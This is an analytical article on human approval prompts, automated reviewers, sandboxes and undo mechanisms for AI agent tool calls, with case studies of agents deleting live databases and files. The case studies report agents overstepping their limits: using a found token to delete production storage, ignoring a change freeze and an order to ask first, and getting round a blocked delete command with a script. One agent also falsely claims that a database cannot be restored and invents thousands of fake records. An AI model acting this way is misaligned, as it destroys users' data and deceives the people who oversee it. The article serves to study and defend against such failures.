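In these studies, people stopped about half of the unwanted requests when such requests were common, and about one in seven when there was only one among routine prompts. The shop's employees would be closer to the second situation, since most refund requests are probably legitimate. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the difference in results.

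### Would fewer prompts catch more?

A host might have reason to ask for confirmation less often. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, 10 of them harmful. If the host asks about every call and the person catches 30% of the harmful ones, the other 7 still run.

Now suppose the host asks only about the 50 calls that nobody can reverse. These include 8 of the harmful calls, and the person, who has far fewer prompts to read, catches 90% of them. The expected number that get through is

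$$(10-8) + 8 \times (1-0.9) = 2.8$$

or about 3. Two of these never reached the person, and the remaining 0.8 is the average number that the person misses.

Fewer prompts also mean less work. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision time for the most effective prompt was 33 seconds. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take more than nine hours and 50 would take less than half an hour.

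The result depends on the assumptions that most harmful calls are among the 50 and that people become much more careful when they see fewer prompts. The table shows what happens when either assumption fails.

| What the host asks about | Harmful calls among them | Share caught | Harmful calls that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 calls | 10 | 30% | 7.0 |
| 50 irreversible calls | 8 | 90% | 2.8 |
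| 50 irreversible calls | 8 | 30% | 7.6 |
| 50 irreversible calls | 3 | 90% | 7.3 |

A person reviewing every call would catch 3 harmful ones. With 8 harmful calls among the 50, selective prompts do better only if the person catches more than 3 of the 8, or 37.5%.

The evidence doesn't support a figure as high as 90%. The best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study stopped 76% of harmful requests, and half of the requests there were harmful. With Anthropic's figures of about 5% late in a session and 17% early on, 9.5 of the 10 harmful calls would go through if the person were asked about everything, and 8.6 would go through if the person were asked about the 50.

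Yan's study also gives some reason to doubt that fewer prompts make people more careful. In one group, a model approved some actions automatically, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 but left all seven excessive actions for the person to judge. Participants in that group approved 46% of these actions, compared with 40% among those who saw every action. But sessions averaged about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter much.

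The calculation also treats all harmful calls as equally bad. Selective prompts look better if somebody notices the two harmful calls that skip the prompt and can easily reverse them. They look worse if the host wrongly classifies calls as reversible and skips the prompt, for example for a lookup that could leak a customer's address.

The shop could require the refund agent to get an employee's approval for any refund above $50, any second refund on the same order, and any refund in a conversation that mentions an exchange. The agent could then prepare the $80 refund for a broken lamp, and an employee would only have to check and approve it.

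In tasks with many steps, the timing of the prompt also matters. Checking too often wastes the user's time, but checking too late can mean repeating many steps after an early mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that schedules checks to keep the total expected time low. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred the scheduled checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. This schedule saves time on work that a user can redo, but a payment needs its check before the money moves, even if checking at another point would be more efficient.

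### Approval by rules or by a second model

A rule can approve routine calls without asking anyone. The shop might automatically approve a refund of up to $50 on a recently delivered order with no earlier refund, and send everything else to an employee.

Rules that people write to avoid confirmation prompts can become too broad. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had created a rule that allowed some shell commands. Anthropic reports that many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

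People may also avoid making a decision when they write rules. In Yan's study, one group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent tried to act, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them. This group stopped only about 40% of excessive actions, compared with 60% for people who were asked to approve or reject every action. The study can't show why.

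A host could instead learn rules from a user's past approvals, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may approve repeatedly out of fatigue rather than preference. Ten quick clicks on "Allow" are therefore weak evidence that the user wants future actions approved automatically.

Another option is to have a second model review each call. In Anthropic's auto mode, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. The reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study, regardless of session length.

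An earlier version did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, missing 17% of them. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

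### Dry runs, delays and undo

A person can also check an action's result instead of the proposed call. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this in *GoEX*, arguing that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than to work out what generated code will do. But checking afterwards is safe only if the user can undo the action or the possible damage is small enough to accept. The paper calls the second condition "damage confinement".

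GoEX, the program that Patil and colleagues built, handles undo differently for each kind of action:

- For a database, it can hold a change open until the user commits it or cancels it. This reliably restores the old state, but other users may have to wait. Alternatively, a language model can write a second operation that reverses the first, which is faster but less certain to work.
- For files, it can save versions with Git, a program that records changes to code and text.
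- For calls to web services, it looks for a known reverse action, such as deleting a message that it has just posted. If it has none, it asks a language model to write one and records whether it worked. Developers who need guarantees can restrict the agent to reverse actions that they have supplied themselves.

Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. For these, GoEX limits which credentials the agent can use. It selects the credentials crudely, by searching the user's request for the names of services, so a request that mentions Slack gives the agent access to Slack but not to the user's bank.

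Patil and colleagues also suggested that services offer dry runs, which show what an action would do without doing it. If the payment service supported dry runs, one could expose the dollars-and-cents bug. The host would send the tool's actual request as a dry run and show the employee the service's reply, "Refund $0.40". The preview would have to come from the payment service, because a preview written by the faulty tool could repeat the model's 40. The employee might still miss the decimal point, so ordinary code should first compare the service's amount with the model's.

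Delaying an action gives people and software time to catch a mistake. The shop could hold each refund in a queue for an hour so that an employee can cancel it before the money moves. A program could watch the queue for unusual patterns, such as several payments on one order. A delay doesn't help if nobody checks the queue, and it makes customers wait. The tool would also have to return "scheduled" rather than "refunded".

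Later systems use some of the same ideas. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a separate review, partly because users can inspect the changes afterwards with version control. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* argues for building more control into the filesystem, so that protection doesn't depend on a user understanding each command. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and blocks actions that break the user's instructions or that it can't assess. With one agent, it reduced the number of runs with harmful effects from 52 to 6 out of 120, without asking anyone to confirm an action. The agent completed 100 legitimate tasks with the monitor, compared with 104 without it.

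### How current agents ask before spending or sending

Consumer agents generally ask the user for approval before making a purchase. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for its Dots personal agents in November 2026. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The agent then pays with a token that stands in for the card details. A fingerprint is good evidence of who approved a purchase, but it doesn't show that they read the total. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the process over time.

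Meta's personal agent, Muse, checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. Meta (2026) describes a separate agent, Sentinel, that must approve anything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user when necessary. Muse can pay with a single-use card number. Users can see a full record of what it has done and plans to do.

For apps connected to ChatGPT, users can choose how often it asks. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings:

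| Setting | What happens |
|---|---|
| Always ask | ChatGPT asks before reading information or changing anything |
| Allow read actions | It asks only before making changes |
| Allow low-risk actions | It handles low-risk actions automatically, and may ask about riskier ones or refuse them |
| Allow all actions | It carries out supported actions without further prompts |

OpenAI says that actions such as sending a message, making a purchase, deleting a record or sharing health information may need extra review. The standard account-wide menu doesn't offer the "Allow all actions" setting, though individual apps may. On some sensitive sites, ChatGPT's browsing agent has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise it.

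Products for businesses often start with stricter settings. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that actions that change data require human approval by default, but an agent's builder can change this. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to approve or reject a call, or return the call so that the person can change its parameters. The second option would let a shop employee correct a refund from $40 to $15 instead of only rejecting it.

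These descriptions don't always match what users see. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. With Claude's email permission set to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created a draft without asking, and a hidden field in the call showed that the call required no approval. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission setting. Its agent mode used a remote browser, where it opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required, and they could find no permission settings for that browser.

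## Which limits would have stopped known accidents?

Since 2025, several people have described how an agent deleted data that it should have left alone, without any attacker. Five of these accidents are documented well enough to compare:

- **PocketOS, April 2026.** The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. A production system is the live one that customers use.
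- **DataTalks.Club, February 2026.** Claude Code destroyed the live systems of a website for online courses.
- **A personal website, July 2026.** Claude Opus 5 wiped a developer's live database after treating it as a disposable one.
- **Matt Shumer's Mac, July 2026.** GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, deleted most of a technology investor's files.
- **SaaStr, July 2025.** An agent from the programming service Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin.

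| | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club | Personal website | Shumer's Mac | SaaStr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model choose? | Deleting a storage volume to fix a credential problem | Deleting everything on a list that now included the live systems | A database comparison that named the live database as disposable | Deleting a folder, with the wrong path | Deleting data during a freeze on changes |
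| What did the tool do? | Deleted the volume immediately | Deleted everything on the list | Reset the database it was given | Deleted the folder it was given | Deleted the data |
| Whose authority did it use? | A token for the company's whole hosting account | The owner's cloud account | Direct access to the live database | The user's own account, without a sandbox | Access to the live database |
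| Was anyone asked? | No | The owner saw the plan and let it run | No | No | No, despite an instruction to ask |
| Could the loss be undone? | Yes, in about three days | Yes, in 24 hours | Mostly | No recovery reported | Yes |
| Which change would have helped most? | A delayed delete | Separate production access | Separate production access | A sandbox | An enforced confirmation |

### PocketOS and the missing delay

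In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes an agent doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to run a single command that deleted the production volume. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

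Some later articles got the facts wrong. Smith (2026) says in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used an AWS key and then hunted down the backups. According to both Crane and Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent used a Railway token and made one call. Mallett (2026) says in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor, which is another company's product.

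A delay before deletion would have helped most. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted them immediately. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. If the API had had the same delay, the deletion could have been undone that afternoon. Instead, Crane's customers spent Saturday without their recent bookings. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

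The delay wouldn't have prevented a short outage, and it only covers deletions made through Railway. If an agent logs in to the database directly and deletes every table, the volume still exists, so Railway has no deleted volume to restore.

A narrower credential might have helped too, but the two accounts differ on whether Railway offered one. Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that Railway's setup process made it easy to pick the broadest kind. None of the token types he lists is limited to one operation, such as changing domains. If the domains belonged to the production site, even a token limited to the production environment might have been able to delete the volume.

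Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. That could have stopped this call, but only if the prompt showed that the volume held production data. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and a person who believed the agent was cleaning up staging could easily have approved it. Many scripts also call Railway's API with nobody present to answer a prompt, which is a good reason for the API to use a delay instead.

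Railway also recommends its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The agent could still have used the token on disk with the server connected, so that token would have to be removed as well. Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

### Backups within the agent's reach

Crane first believed that the deletion had also destroyed his backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy he could find was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the API call had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway used, but he reports that the customer got all the data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's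 message of 27 April confirming the recovery. Crane's original post is still a good source on the deletion, but its account of the lost data is out of date.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes a similar surprise at DataTalks.Club, which he founded. He knew that Amazon's cloud service, AWS, made a backup every night, but when he went to restore it, he found that AWS had deleted the backups along with the database, which had 1,943,200 rows of students' answers in one table alone. AWS support found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

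In both cases, the customer had backups but couldn't recover them without the hosting company's help. A copy in a separate account, which the agent's credentials couldn't reach, would have shortened both outages. According to Railway's *Backups* documentation, wiping a volume still deletes all its backups, so customers need a copy elsewhere. Grigorev now keeps copies outside the database and restores one every night to check that it works.

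An untested backup may fail when somebody needs it. In October 2026, the Swedish edition of the TV show *The Challenge* lost its finished edit weeks before release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the edit. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI, so the agent's part is only alleged. The program director said nobody could recover the edit because a backup system had failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the season again.

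Backups only help with data, though. If the refund agent pays the wrong customers, restoring last night's backup of the order database won't bring the money back. It would also remove the record of those payments.

### A person who let the command run

Grigorev saw a warning sign before the accident at DataTalks.Club. He was setting up a second website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and lists them in a "state file". He had left that file on his old laptop when he moved to a new one, so Terraform started from an empty list and began to create everything again. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview about the accident, he recalls that Terraform planned to create about a hundred items when he expected five or six.

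Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder. Terraform's list now described the live course platform. The agent then suggested `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list, as a simpler way to finish the cleanup. Grigorev thought this made sense and didn't stop it.

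Grigorev was running Claude Code with its permission checks turned off, but an ordinary prompt might have changed little, since he saw the proposal and agreed with it. Although he teaches Terraform, he didn't know that the state file had changed. To stop him, a confirmation would have needed to list what was about to be deleted, including the course database.

Separate production access would have been more reliable. The agent had advised him to set up the new website as its own project, but he refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. A separate project would have given him no reason to bring the production state file into that folder. But the agent would still have had access to production, because both projects would have used the same AWS account. With separate accounts, the agent couldn't have used the new site's credentials to delete the old site.

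Separate accounts don't protect the live site when the agent has to work on it. For such cases, Grigorev turned on deletion protection, an AWS setting that blocks the deletion of a database until someone turns the setting off. An agent with enough rights could turn it off too, but that takes a separate, deliberate step.

### A live database in place of a test one

The developer of the personal website gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report based on the developer's post on Reddit, explains the mistake. The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. For this, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it wipes and rebuilds. The agent supplied the address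 of the live database instead:

```text
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url <live database>
```

Prisma wiped all 22 tables. It then started to rebuild them from outdated instructions that didn't mention two of them, so those two disappeared completely. The agent stopped to check the damage and told the developer it was to blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

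Separating production access is again the best single change. An agent with only a test copy of the database couldn't have passed the live address to Prisma. A read-only login for the live database would also have worked, because the database would have rejected the wipe. Neither limit helps at the end of such a job, when somebody has to apply the repaired database structure to the live site. The developer then needs a fresh backup and a review of the exact changes.

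A confirmation prompt would have been weak protection here, because "diff" usually means a comparison, which doesn't normally change anything. To spot the danger, the developer would have had to notice the address at the end of the command and know what Prisma does with a shadow database. Labels wouldn't have helped either. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex always asks before calling an app's tool labelled destructive, but a command typed into a shell carries no label.

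### Full access to a computer

Shumer's agent was cleaning up files when it ran `rm -rf`, a command that permanently deletes files, on his home folder, which holds a user's personal files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), a second agent, which was reviewing the work, had filled in the wrong value for `$HOME`, the setting that stores the folder's location. Shumer stopped the command after it had deleted much of the folder.

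OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of similar reports. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that the model most often tried to point `$HOME` to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. These deletions happened mainly when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without its sandbox or automatic review. Shumer acknowledged using full access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

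The sandbox would probably have prevented this loss. In the standard automatic mode that OpenAI described in March 2026, Codex could change files in its working folder but had to ask before editing anything outside it. Blocking the command `rm -rf` would have been less reliable. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev retells a story he saw on Twitter in which Codex was blocked from running that command and wrote a Python script that deleted the files anyway. This is only an anecdote, but it is technically plausible because many commands can delete a file.

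A sandbox doesn't protect the folder the agent works in. In September 2026, a developer said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* notes that this claim rests on a single Reddit post, which its author later deleted. If it is true, the files were probably where a sandbox would have let the agent change them, so a recent copy stored elsewhere would have been better protection.

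### An instruction to ask first

The SaaStr accident is the oldest of the five and the least well documented here. This account comes from Adversa AI, a security company. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

A confirmation enforced in code would have helped most. If Replit's software had held every deletion until Lemkin approved it, he would almost certainly have refused this one, since he had just asked for a freeze. Read-only access during the freeze would also have blocked the deletion, without asking him to confirm anything.

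Neither limit would have corrected what the agent said afterwards. It told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but the restore worked when he tried it. After an accident, a person should therefore check the recovery options directly instead of relying on what the agent says about them. The agent also created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

The same caution applies to the "confession" that made the PocketOS case famous. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The list shows that the rules were available to the model and didn't stop it, but it is much weaker evidence of why the model made the call, because the model wrote it afterwards.

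### Broken tools or permissive ones?

In at least four of the five accidents, the tool worked as written, and the problem was how much a single mistaken call could do. Railway's API deleted the volume named in the request, Terraform deleted what was in the state file, Prisma reset the database it was given, and `rm` removed the folder. A developer who tested these four tools for bugs beforehand would have found that the deletions worked correctly. The SaaStr account has too little technical detail to tell whether the tool worked as written there too.

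Some software around the tools did malfunction. Railway's dashboard made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. This didn't cause the deletion, but it made the recovery more frightening. Crane also describes another case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor agent deleted files after a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Cursor enforced Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. The limit existed but its code failed, so limits need testing as much as the tools they restrict.

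The model also made a bad choice in each accident, and a better model might have avoided some of these accidents. But Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol were their makers' flagship models at the time, so PocketOS and Shumer couldn't have bought a better one from the same company.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

As with bug reports, people mostly publish accidents that are easy to notice, and they also favour dramatic ones. The shop might fix its 40-cent refunds without telling anyone. So we can't conclude from these cases, where the tools worked as written, that tool bugs rarely cause harm. Incident collections such as the AI Incident Database have the same bias, because they generally list only incidents already reported elsewhere. Three of the five cases also come from individuals or very small teams, and large companies may investigate similar accidents privately.

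There is also no published count of the calls that went well, or of the harmful calls that a sandbox or a narrow token blocked. OpenAI said the GPT-5.6 deletions were extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, but without the total number of sessions, a handful of deletions could mean one in a thousand sessions or one in ten million. The judgements about which limit would have helped come from reasoning through each case, and no experiment has tested them.

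Most of the accounts come from people or companies with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers when he wrote his, Railway was defending its product, and OpenAI was explaining its own model's behaviour. Secondary sources add errors. One article listed in the AI Incident Database dates the personal website's accident to early August, but Antipov reported it on 30 July. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a press article, says the deletions affected users globally, while OpenAI spoke of a handful of reports.

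Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a larger collection, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI systems, so it has an interest in a high number. A researcher would have to trace each case to a first-hand account before using the total as evidence.
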